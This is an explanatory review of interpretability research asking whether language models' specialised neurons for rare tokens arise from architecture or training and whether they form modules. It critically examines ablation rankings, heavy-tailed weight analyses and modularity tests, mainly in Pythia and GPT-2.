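# Rare-Token Specialisation in Language Models: Built into the Architecture or Produced by Training?

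## What is a rare token, and what would count as specialised capacity for it?

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and at each step the model uses the text so far to assign every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A small number of tokens make up most of any text while tens of thousands seldom appear, so a model in training gets far more practice on some tokens than on others. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, reported that a few neurons near the output of several models have an outsized influence on the prediction of rare tokens, although nobody had assigned those neurons that role. Their finding bears on the old question of whether a neural network's capacity for exceptional cases has to be designed in or can arise from training, and whether capacity that arises from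 training is concentrated in one place.

### Tokens and Zipf's law

Many current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a corpus into a new symbol, and repeats (Berman and Stapleton, 2026, *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*). Common words soon become single tokens, while an unusual word often stays in several pieces. Each piece may be quite common, so a rare word need not contain any rare token. Common text can also produce rare tokens, because some entries join the vocabulary only as a step towards a longer, more common token and hardly ever appear alone (*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, 2025).

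Zipf's law describes how unequal the frequencies are. Rank the tokens from most to least frequent, and the frequency of each is roughly the top frequency divided by its rank. Since all the shares must add up to one, the token of rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has the share

$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H_V}, \qquad H_V = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1V .$$

For an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $H_V$ is about 11.4. The top token then makes up about 9% of the text, and the token of rank 10,000 appears about once in 114,000 tokens, so a person could read a whole novel without meeting it. Pythia, a suite of open models used in much of this research, was trained on 300 billion tokens. In that much text, the same token would occur about 2.6 million times, and the last token in the ranking about 526,000 times. "Rare" here therefore means rare relative to other tokens, and the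 model has usually been trained on many examples of a rare token.

The idealisation is fairly good in the middle of the ranking. The formula predicts that the top 2,500 tokens make up 74% of the text. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, counted words rather than tokens and found that the top 2,500 made up 74.4% and 75.5% of two web corpora. He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, fitted a straight line to frequency against rank on logarithmic scales. The fit improved from an R² of 0.69 with 2,000 tokens to 0.94 with 50,000. Berman and Stapleton note that the law fails at both ends of the ranking, since the top few words occur even more often than it predicts and the bottom is irregular, partly because of words that occur only once in a dataset.

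That irregular bottom matters because researchers draw the line for "rare" in very different places. *Emergent Specialization*, by Liu and colleagues, counted tokens as rare if they were below the 50th percentile of frequency and were correctly spelled English words. If the percentile counts vocabulary entries, the lower half of the idealised vocabulary makes up about 6% of the text, and the token of rank 10,000 falls on the common side. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), discarded the extreme tail, whose tokens behaved inconsistently, and then took those below the 15th percentile, which by the same arithmetic make up under 2% of the text. It treated all tokens above that line as common, including many that the earlier paper had treated as rare.

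*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), a third paper from the same line of work, sets the threshold for a rare token at the 50th percentile in its main text and at fewer than 100 occurrences in the OpenWebText corpus in its appendix. These two thresholds cannot give the same set of tokens. On the Zipf curve, the least frequent of 50,000 tokens would occur about 12,000 times in 7 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the amount on which Chung and Kim trained models. A token with fewer than 100 occurrences falls far below the curve and is probably among those that *Distributed Specialization* excluded.

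In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided tokens into frequency bands instead of using a single cut-off. They measured frequency per million tokens in The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and each band spanned a factor of about 3.5. They included only whole lowercase words and matched word length across bands, because rare tokens tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, and the effects of either property could be mistaken for effects of frequency.

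### From token to prediction

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. Its embedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, converts input tokens into vectors. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, typically 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

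An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It scores the query at the current position against the keys there and at all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. This lets a model use the plural subject "the keys" at the start of a sentence to choose "are" over "is" several words later.

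The MLP works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$n_i = \phi\big(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}\cdot x + b_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = c + \sum_i n_i\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} .$$

Here $x$ is the normalised vector at one position, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that passes large positive values through and moves negative ones towards zero. The $w$ vectors, the numbers $b_i$ and the vector $c$ are learned. The values $n_i$ form the hidden layer. Each entry in this layer is a neuron, and $n_i$ is its activation. A neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}$ determine when it is active, and its output weights $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ determine what it adds to the result. The original transformer had vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons in each MLP.

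Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update at layer $\ell$, and the readout after the last layer $L$, in two lines:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

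LN is the final LayerNorm, which centres the vector and brings it to a standard scale. The unembedding $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token and produces one score, or logit, for each. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. Only the LayerNorm and the unembedding lie between the last MLP's neurons and the logits, which is why the rare-token studies examine those neurons.

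Training adjusts all these weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the token that actually came next. A model that predicted tokens from their Zipf frequencies alone, without using context, would have a loss of 2.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) on the most frequent token and 11.6 on the token of rank 10,000. Real models use context but still predict rare tokens poorly. When Chung and Kim enlarged the vocabulary of a small model from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, even though the loss over all text fell slightly, from 3.18 to 3.14.

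A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in a block with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The designer sets the number of experts and the form of the router, and training determines what each expert handles.

### Testing for specialisation by intervention

Mean ablation measures one neuron's effect on the loss. The experimenter fixes the neuron's activation $n_i$ at its average value $\bar n_i$, which changes the final vector from $x$ to $x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, and records how much the loss changes. Liu and colleagues took the method from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), by Stolfo and colleagues, and averaged the absolute change over many tokens. This average shows the size of a neuron's effect but not whether the neuron was raising or lowering the loss.

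A part of a model specialises in rare tokens if it matters more for them than for other tokens. Ablating a neuron therefore has to be tested on both rare and common tokens, since a neuron with a large effect on rare tokens may have an equally large effect on everything. Rare tokens could also show larger effects merely because they are hard to predict. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If ablation shifts that logit by the same small amount everywhere, the loss changes about ten times as much on a token that had almost no probability as on one that had 90%. The appendix to *No Clustering, No Routing* describes matching rare and common tokens for length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but does not mention matching them for baseline loss. However, a difference in difficulty would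 tend to raise the scores of all neurons, so it does not by itself explain why a few should stand out.

Structural differences are weaker evidence of specialisation than differences under ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used tokens of different frequency to extract circuits from the same models. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that is sufficient for most of the model's performance on a task. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but each worked about as well on the other's tokens, so the functional tests did not support the specialisation that the structural differences suggested.

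### Two questions, often run together

If a model has specialised capacity for rare tokens, we can classify that capacity by where it came from and how it is organised. It is architectural if the design fixed it before training, and emergent if it was absent at the start and training produced it without a part reserved for the purpose. It is modular if it is a separable group of units with its own route of access, and distributed if its units are scattered through shared parts of the model and reached in the same way as everything else.

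An answer to one question does not settle the other, since every combination is possible:

| | Modular | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Architectural** | A separate expert, with a fixed rule that sends rare tokens to it | An ordinary MLP in which the designer freezes the output weights of scattered neurons so that they favour rare tokens |
| **Emergent** | Neurons in a uniform layer that training binds into a tight group, fed by one or two attention heads | Neurons in a uniform layer that training differentiates here and there, fed by the same heads as their neighbours |

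The frozen-weights design is a thought experiment, but researchers have found compact structure that emerges in training, at least for behaviours unrelated to rare tokens. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces agreement in Pythia-1B to a circuit that can be pruned to 18 neurons and one attention head. During training, the main route shifted gradually from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13, which is hard to reconcile with a location reserved in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. Ablations in six trained models showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

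A built-in module can fail to specialise. For example, an MoE layer may have dozens of experts, but if its router sends each of them much the same mixture of rare and common tokens, none of them specialises in rare tokens.

The literature tends to merge two questions, how specialised capacity is organised and where it comes from. Liu, for example, concludes that rare-token specialisation arises through "distributed, training-driven differentiation rather than architectural modularity". But the paper's tests for clustering and routing measure only organisation. Evidence about origin requires comparing a model at successive points in training, and Liu lists the developmental path among the things the study does not establish. *Emergent Specialization* did follow checkpoints, which gives some support to the claim that training drives the specialisation.

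### What each hypothesis predicts

*Distributed Specialization* compares two competing hypotheses about organisation, both with roots in cognitive science. The modular hypothesis draws on MoE models and on complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995. According to that theory, the brain has a neocortical system that slowly extracts regularities and a hippocampal system that quickly stores particular, infrequent episodes. By analogy, a language model might need one mechanism for common tokens and another for rare ones. Because the two brain systems are anatomically distinct, the analogy brings in a claim about architecture as well as the claim about modules, which may be one reason the two questions get confused. The distributed hypothesis comes from the work of Rumelhart, Hinton and others on parallel distributed processing in the 1980s,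 in which the same units take part in many representations and differences lie in connection strengths.

If the modular hypothesis is right, the neurons that matter for rare tokens should form clusters, particular attention heads should route rare tokens to them, and they should be on for the special cases and off otherwise. If the distributed hypothesis is right, these neurons should work together but be scattered through the layer, rare tokens should reach them through the ordinary attention heads, and their activation should vary by degrees with context.

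In these papers, "spatial clustering" means that neurons form groups in a graph whose links represent how strongly their activations depend on one another. It does not refer to the neurons' positions in the MLP, which are arbitrary. If the neurons are shuffled and each keeps its input and output weights, the model still computes the same function.

Coordinated activation does little to distinguish the distributed hypothesis from the modular one, because we would expect it under either. Liu and colleagues count it in favour of the distributed hypothesis and expect largely independent activation inside a module, but by their own measure of clustering, a module is a set of neurons whose activations are strongly related. Choosing between the hypotheses therefore depends mainly on whether the coordinated neurons separate into groups and whether rare tokens reach them by a separate route.

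## Which neurons matter most for rare tokens, and when do they appear?

Both the modular and the distributed hypothesis assume that some neurons are unusually important for rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li looked for them by ablating neurons in the last MLP one at a time and ranking them by how much the loss changed. They published the first ranking in *Emergent Specialization* in May 2025. In September they extended it to larger models and to common tokens in *Distributed Specialization*, and Liu made a similar comparison alone in *No Clustering, No Routing*.

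### Ranking neurons by influence

All three papers used 25,088 tokens from C4, a corpus of web pages. For each neuron $i$, Liu and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta\text{loss}(i)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{x}^{(i)}\big)\Big| .$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the model's final vector $x$ after mean ablation of neuron $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Because the absolute value is taken before the average, a neuron that lowers the loss on half of the tokens and raises it equally on the other half gets a high score. Liu defines influence only as the absolute change in loss, without specifying whether the average is taken first. If it is, that neuron would score zero, and the rankings in the papers would not be strictly comparable.

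Liu and colleagues then sorted the neurons from most to least influential and plotted influence against rank $r$ on logarithmic scales. Part of the curve is close to a straight line, which means that influence there follows a power law with steepness $\kappa$ and height $\beta$. The deviation $\delta$ is the distance of a neuron from that line:

$$\log \Delta\text{loss}(r) \approx \beta-\kappa\log r, \qquad \delta(r)=\log \Delta\text{loss}(r)-(\beta-\kappa\log r).$$

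Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and predicts a loss change of 0.02 nats for the top neuron, and therefore 0.002 nats for the neuron at rank 10. If ablating the rank-10 neuron changes the loss by 0.0036 nats, its deviation is $\ln(0.0036/0.002)=\ln 1.8$, or about 0.59. A deviation of 0.5 means that a neuron has about 65% more influence than the line predicts, and 0.1 means about 11% more.

The "plateau" is the range of ranks in which $\delta$ stays above some positive value. The name is a little misleading, because the neurons in that range are not equally influential. Liu and colleagues report that influence in the plateau declines with rank about as steeply as in the power-law range, but from a higher level. If the curve flattened out towards the top, the top neurons would fall below the extended line.

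### How many neurons stand out?

In Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues placed 1.7% of neurons in the plateau and 87.4% in a tail where influence decays faster than a power law. The remaining 11% or so follow the power law. The model's last MLP has 4,096 neurons, so about 70 would be in the plateau and nearly 3,600 would have a negligible effect on rare tokens.

*Distributed Specialization* puts the plateau at "around 1%" of neurons, which is roughly 40 to 100 neurons in the models it covers, since their last MLPs have between 4,096 and 10,240. Liu describes a plateau of the top 15 to 20 neurons in Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL, with deviations above 0.5. For Pythia-410M, this is at most 0.5% of the layer, or between a fifth and a third of the earlier count for the same model. Part of the difference may come from the cut-off, since *Emergent Specialization* set its boundaries with a change-point algorithm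 and manual inspection. But that paper's plot of deviations late in training shows only about the top 20 neurons clearly above the line. The papers agree that the group is small, but its size depends heavily on where the researcher draws the boundary.

Chance can also produce large deviations at the top of any such ranking. If no special group existed and the neurons' influences were independent draws from a single power-law distribution with a slope of 1.84, the value that Liu reports for common tokens, the neuron at rank 15 would typically land about 0.5 above or below the line, and the top neuron would typically miss it by more than 2. Neighbouring ranks would also tend to miss in the same direction. A run of 15 or 20 neurons with deviations above 0.5 could therefore arise by chance in one model, and none of the three papers compares the plateau with this baseline. The better argument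 against chance is that *Distributed Specialization* reports a deviation in the same direction in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia.

### The comparison with common tokens

*Emergent Specialization* measured influence only on rare tokens, so it could not show that the plateau was specific to them. The September papers also measured influence on common tokens. Liu found that it followed a power law with a slope of 1.84 ± 0.12 and an R² of 0.94, with no plateau. Liu and colleagues also report a smooth decline for common tokens.

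Liu adds that 95% of neurons lay within 0.1 of the common-token line. This is weak evidence against a plateau, because the remaining 5% would be 320 neurons in GPT-2 XL, far more than the 15 to 20 at issue. Some of those 320 must also lie far from the line. If the fit gave every neuron equal weight, an R² of 0.94 at that slope implies a typical deviation of about 0.46 across the whole layer, so the remaining 5% would have to deviate by about 2. These outliers may all be at the bottom of the ranking, since a conference abstract by Liu and colleagues reports a rapid-decay range for common tokens as well. The case for a missing plateau therefore depends on the plotted curves, not the summary statistics.

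Even without a plateau, influence on common tokens can be highly concentrated in a few neurons. With a slope of 1.84, influence falls by a factor of 3.6 each time the rank doubles. If the power law held from the first neuron to the last, the top 20 neurons would account for about 95% of the layer's summed influence on common tokens.

A test of specialisation has to compare the same neuron on rare and common tokens, but $\delta$ compares different neurons on a single set of tokens. A neuron could therefore lie above the fitted line for rare tokens and still be among the most influential for common ones. None of the papers publishes the fitted lines for rare and common tokens side by side, or reports how many neurons rank near the top for both. Liu writes that the plateau neurons are "largely inactive during common token processing", but gives no activation levels for the two kinds of token.

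### Rare by which measure?

The papers' differing thresholds for rarity affect what the plateau can be evidence of.

| Paper | Tokens counted as rare | Models in the influence results | Common tokens | Plateau over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Below the 50th percentile, correctly spelled | Pythia and GPT-2, 70M to 1.5B | Not measured | Plotted |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, extreme tail removed | Pythia and GPT-2, up to 2.8B | No plateau | Not plotted |
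| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Below the 50th percentile, or under 100 occurrences | Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL | No plateau | Not plotted |

A percentile can be a share of the vocabulary or a share of the tokens in running text, and the two give very different cutoffs. On the idealised Zipf curve for 50,000 tokens, the lower half of the vocabulary begins at rank 25,000, but the lower half of the text begins at about rank 170. For the 15th percentile, the cutoffs are rank 42,500 and roughly rank 9,000. Liu chose the 50th percentile "to ensure balanced sample sizes", which suggests a count of running text. If so, the "rare" half would include many everyday words.

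Liu cannot have used the limit of 100 occurrences to select tokens for the influence ranking. A token that occurs 100 times in 7 billion tokens of OpenWebText would be expected to occur about 0.0004 times in a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, if it is about as frequent there. Even if there were a thousand such tokens, the sample would probably contain none of them. Liu more likely used the limit for the matched pairs of rare and common tokens described in the appendix.

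Liu and colleagues checked several percentile thresholds and report that the pattern stayed qualitatively the same, but they give no figures. They left out the extreme tail, so the plateau they found applies to moderately rare tokens. It is little evidence about the very rarest tokens, for which a special mechanism might seem most useful.

### The plateau over the course of training

*Emergent Specialization* provides the direct evidence that training creates the plateau. Liu and colleagues plotted the deviation at several of Pythia's released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Early in training, the deviation was close to zero for roughly the top 55 neurons, so one power law described even the most influential. Later, the top four or so rose above the power law. By late in training, about the top 20 were above it, and the highest-ranked neurons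 deviated most.

The model's architecture is the same at every checkpoint, so the change must come from training. The plateau is emergent by this test, because if the architecture alone were enough to produce it, it should have been visible from the start.

Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons afresh at each checkpoint, so the curve shows how unequal the layer became but not whether the same neurons kept gaining influence. A small group might have specialised steadily, or neurons might have moved in and out of the top 20 throughout. The curve also covers only rare tokens. The finding that common tokens show no plateau comes from fully trained models, in papers that used a different cutoff for rarity. Nobody has yet published an experiment that connects the two results by plotting the deviation for rare and common tokens at the same checkpoints to see when they diverge.

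The later papers add little on timing. *Distributed Specialization* describes specialisation as gradual, and the conference abstract by Liu and colleagues describes plateau neurons as emerging progressively, but neither plots the plateau over training. Liu's single-author paper does not claim to have established the developmental path. *Emergent Specialization* describes an appendix figure as showing a similar development in GPT-2, but OpenAI released GPT-2 only as finished models, and Liu and colleagues name no other source of checkpoints.

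The late appearance of the plateau fits the evidence on the order in which models learn tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimated when a model learned each token and found that it learned low-frequency tokens substantially later than frequent ones. This timing does not show which change causes the other. Specialised neurons might allow a model to learn rare tokens, or a few neurons might gain influence over rare tokens only because the model has begun to predict them.

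### Is there a phase transition?

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the specialised neurons emerge through "distinct phase transitions during training". They compare the influence curve with a second-order phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature. At that temperature, the first derivative of the magnet's free energy with respect to temperature is continuous, but the second derivative is not. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern where the power-law range gives way to the rapid-decay tail. The slope of the curve appeared continuous there, but its rate of change appeared to jump.

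Their way of estimating the slope could produce this signature by itself. They compared the influence at rank $r$ with the influence at rank $e \cdot r$, about 2.7 times further down, and divided by the difference in the logarithms, which is 1. Suppose the true curve is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its slope jumps there. As the window between the two ranks passes over the corner, the estimated slope moves steadily from the old value to the new one. The estimate is continuous, but its rate of change jumps as each end of the window crosses the corner. An ordinary bend in the curve would look much the same.

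The analogy is weak in other ways too. In physics, researchers take the derivative with respect to a quantity they can vary, such as temperature, and a true singularity appears only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Here the horizontal axis is a neuron's position in a sorted list of a few thousand. Evidence for a transition would need to show that the bend becomes sharper in wider layers, but Liu and colleagues report only that it becomes better defined later in training. The bend's location is also uncertain, since the text puts it near a log rank of 5, or about rank 150, while the published percentages for Pythia-410M would put it near rank 520.

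The bend also concerns the lower end of the power-law range, not the plateau, which develops gradually according to the paper. *Distributed Specialization* replaced "phase" with "regime" and did not repeat the claim. Gradual growth describes the evidence better.

### Heavy tails in the weights

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of specialisation in the neurons' weights, using heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory Martin and Mahoney developed in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The theory concerns the eigenvalues of a layer's correlation matrix $W^\top W$, which measure how much of the layer's weight lies along each of a set of independent directions. For random weights, the eigenvalues stay within a narrow band. Training adds correlations, and in a well-trained large network a few eigenvalues become much larger than the rest, giving the distribution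 a heavy tail.

How heavy-tailed a layer becomes depends on training as well as on design. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), Martin and Mahoney moved the layers of a small image classifier from random-like to heavy-tailed by reducing only the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2. Accuracy on new data also improved.

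The exponent $\alpha$ describes the tail: the density of eigenvalues falls as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a lower $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Liu and colleagues took their procedure for estimating it from work on pruning, the removal of unneeded weights. In that work, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, define the Hill estimate from the $k$ largest of $n$ eigenvalues as

$$\alpha_{\text{Hill}} = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)} .$$

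In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu and colleagues applied the method to groups of 50 neurons. They separately compared neurons that raise the probability of rare tokens (boosting) and neurons that lower it (suppressing) with randomly chosen neurons. The table lists their results in order of the width of the model's vectors.

| Model | Width | Boosting | Suppressing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
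| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

In every model, both groups of influential neurons have a lower exponent than the random group. The exponents range from 1.57 to 4.30 for the influential groups and from 6.37 to 9.33 for the random ones. Liu and colleagues also followed the exponents over training and found that, after an initial phase, the influential neurons had lower values at nearly all points.

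They interpret values below 2 as a sign of functional specialisation, but only three of the ten influential groups have such values, all of them suppressing groups in GPT-2. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) associates an exponent of exactly 2 with ideal learning and places the boundary with overfitting there. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) summarises the theory as classing layers between 2 and 6 as well trained, those below 2 as overfitted and those above 6 as underfitted. By that standard, values below 2 would indicate that the suppressing neurons in GPT-2 had memorised too much, not that they had specialised.

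Even the count of three is doubtful, because the formula printed by Liu and colleagues omits the "1 +" that Lu and colleagues include. If Liu and colleagues computed the exponents as printed, each value is 1 too low, and no group is below the threshold of 2.

The size of the groups also makes it hard to read the values on the theory's scale. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that a long, narrow matrix has more tightly packed eigenvalues than a square one and therefore looks less heavy-tailed, however well trained it is. Fifty neurons in GPT-2 XL give a matrix of 50 by 1,600, which is about as narrow as any in this literature. As this bias would predict, the exponent for the random groups in the table rises with every increase in width, from 6.37 at 512 to 9.33 at 1,600, whether the model is a Pythia or a GPT-2. The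 high values probably reflect the shape of the matrices more than any property of the neurons.

Shape cannot explain the gap between the influential and random groups within each model, because both groups have the same shape. The gap is large in GPT-2 but less certain in Pythia-70M, because a Hill estimate from 25 independent values would have a standard error of around 20%, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these figures.

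A more ordinary explanation for the gap is how the neurons were chosen. Neurons with large output weights can change the final vector a lot, so ranking by influence tends to select them. If a few neurons in the group have much larger weights than the rest, they produce a few large eigenvalues and so a low exponent, whatever the neurons do. A comparison with random neurons matched for weight size would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues do not describe one.

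Together, the boosting and suppressing groups also contain more neurons than the plateau. They have 100, while the widest count for the plateau of Pythia-410M is about 70 and Liu's count is 15 to 20. Most of the neurons used to calculate these exponents may therefore belong to the power-law range rather than the plateau.

Mason-Williams and colleagues question whether the exponent measures anything about function. They trained 100 small image classifiers and then reset individual layers to their initial values. Resetting some layers hardly affected accuracy, yet it moved those layers' exponents far outside the "good" range. Other networks kept a good exponent while their accuracy collapsed. The researchers also found that a power law usually describes the eigenvalues poorly. They tested whole layers, not slices of 50 neurons, but their results weaken the inference from a low exponent to a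 special function. The claim of specialisation therefore has to rest mostly on the influence ranking.

### Scope and independent checks

All of these results come from fairly small, older GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and they cover only the last MLP. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers and attention heads probably also contribute to the handling of rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* says that specialisation becomes stronger as models grow, but it doesn't report the plateau's strength for each size. The exponents in the table also don't fall steadily with size, since GPT-2 Large has higher values than GPT-2 Small.

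As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of the plateau. The three papers share a first author and most of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the work as background, but studied circuits for copying text and did not rank last-layer neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* had already identified neurons that shift a model's output towards or away from overall token frequencies. This makes frequency-sensitive neurons plausible, but does not confirm that a separate group of neurons handles rare tokens.

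*Darkness Visible* (2026), the closest independent study, instead shows that neurons can appear to respond to rare tokens when they actually follow the model's confidence. It examined seven neurons that tend to agree with one another. Before the MLP, the model's top next token had an average probability of 0.249 where all seven agreed and 0.057 where none did, and this relationship remained after controlling for token frequency. The study did not test the plateau neurons.

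## Are the rare-token neurons a module or spread through the layer?

The influence ranking treats each neuron separately, so it cannot show whether the top-ranked neurons form a unit. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the plateau neurons cluster, whether they activate together, and whether particular attention heads feed them. They concluded that the specialisation is distributed. However, the clustering results differ between their papers, and the clustering test would miss a single rare-token module.

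### Do the neurons form clusters?

A conference abstract by Liu and colleagues describes rare-token neurons as "spatially dispersed across the last MLP layer". The order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary, so "dispersed" can only refer to a graph of their activations.

Each neuron is a node in this graph, and the weight of a link shows how strongly the activations of two neurons are related. Modularity, $Q$, measures how well a graph divides into communities:

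$$Q=\sum_{c}\left(\frac{W_c}{m}-\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The sum runs over the communities. $W_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$, and $m$ is the total weight of all links in the graph. $K_c$ is the sum of the link weights of each neuron in the community, so a link between two members counts twice. The squared term is the share of link weight we would expect inside the community if links formed at random and each neuron kept its total link weight. $Q$ is therefore the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance. If the neurons form two equal groups with links only inside each group, $Q$ is 0.5.

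The Louvain algorithm searches for the division with the highest $Q$. It starts with every neuron in its own community and moves each neuron to whichever neighbouring community raises $Q$ the most. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats until $Q$ stops rising. Because it looks for the best division, it finds some communities even in random graphs, so a value of $Q$ means little without a baseline. Both papers used same-sized groups of randomly chosen neurons as the baseline.

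| Paper | Model | Q, plateau neurons | Q, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Pythia-410M | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.07 and 0.11 | 0.09 |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| | Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Liu gives two values for each model because he analysed excitatory and inhibitory plateau neurons separately. None of the four values differs significantly from the random baseline, and a second method, spectral clustering, gave the same null result. In every model in *Distributed Specialization*, by contrast, $Q$ is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for plateau neurons as for random ones.

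The text of *Distributed Specialization* also doesn't match its table. The text gives 0.39 and 0.38 for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, but the table gives them for the 1B and 1.4B models. The table is probably right, since the paper's other tables cover the same sizes. If the text is right, the two papers report 0.38 and at most 0.05 for Pythia-410M.

Both papers report $Q$ for GPT-2 XL, with a value of 0.27 in one and 0.07 to 0.11 in the other. The difference may be partly due to how the papers define a link. Liu used the correlation between two neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts and dropped links weaker than 0.1. He also used a signed version of $Q$, which scores positive and negative links separately and subtracts one result from the other. Liu and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one neuron's activation from another's. It is never negative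 and also picks up nonlinear relationships.

Mutual information gives strong relationships much more weight than correlation does. If activations followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 would count five times as much as a correlation of 0.1 in Liu's graph, but about 29 times as much in a mutual-information graph. A few closely related pairs could dominate the mutual-information graph and make its communities look sharper. This might explain why random neurons in GPT-2 XL score 0.18 by one method and 0.09 by the other, but it doesn't explain why plateau neurons score higher than random ones by only one of the methods.

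### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of absence

Liu and colleagues still conclude that the neurons are distributed, because the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. But a non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a large one, especially if the groups are small or the measurements noisy. Showing that plateau neurons are no more clustered than random ones would require evidence that any difference is too small to matter.

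Their estimates suggest the opposite. The gaps in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, at 0.22 and 0.23, are larger than the significant gap of 0.16 in Pythia-2.8B. Plateau neurons also score higher in all five models, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if there were no real difference and the models were independent. Models from the same family are not fully independent, so this calculation overstates the evidence, but the table still supports clustering more than its absence.

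Liu's null result is more informative because his estimates are close to the baseline, but his test could only have detected strong clustering. The random groups in Pythia-410M have a $Q$ of 0.04 ± 0.04. If the ±0.04 is the spread between groups, a plateau group would need a $Q$ of about 0.12, three times the random average, to stand out clearly.

### A single module would score zero

A more basic problem with both analyses is that the graph for the plateau neurons contains no other neurons. $Q$ therefore measures whether the plateau splits into subgroups, whereas the modular hypothesis is that the plateau as a whole is separate from the rest of the layer. Suppose 20 plateau neurons formed a perfect module, with equally strong links between every pair. The best division would put them all in one community, which would contain all the link weight, as expected by chance. $Q$ would then be zero,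 which is probably lower than for a random group.

A low $Q$ is therefore compatible with either one tight module or no module. The high values in *Distributed Specialization* suggest that the plateau contains several subgroups, and the average community there has 7 to 15 neurons. Neither result shows whether rare-token neurons are more closely related to each other than to their neighbours in the layer.

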